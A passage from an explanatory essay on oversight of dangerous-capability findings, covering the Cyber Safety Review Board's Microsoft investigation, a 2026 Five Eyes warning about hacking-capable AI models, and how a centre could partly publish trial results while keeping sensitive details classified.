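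A review after the event could also help, though the best-known example in cybersecurity had mixed results. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, investigated a 2023 break-in at Microsoft by Chinese hackers. Microsoft had publicly given the wrong cause, and the board blamed the break-in on a "cascade" of avoidable errors. According to Egan and colleagues, the board completed only three major investigations. Its members were part-time, and it could not force companies to hand over information. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025. A similar board for biological findings would need the legal power to demand information and members with enough time to read it.

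Agencies can sometimes publish their conclusion. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were "months away" from wide availability. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, outside experts who examined the models replied that the models were not an entirely new threat. People responsible for hospitals and power stations could hear both views and decide how quickly to act.

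A centre could treat Larch's trial in much the same way. It could publish the number of participants, the two success rates and the interval, while keeping the task and the model's weaknesses secret. Statisticians could then judge how far the result can be relied on. But publishing anything about the case of the two users might warn them or expose the foreign source, so a judge and reviewers with clearances would have to check it, and the public would have to trust them.
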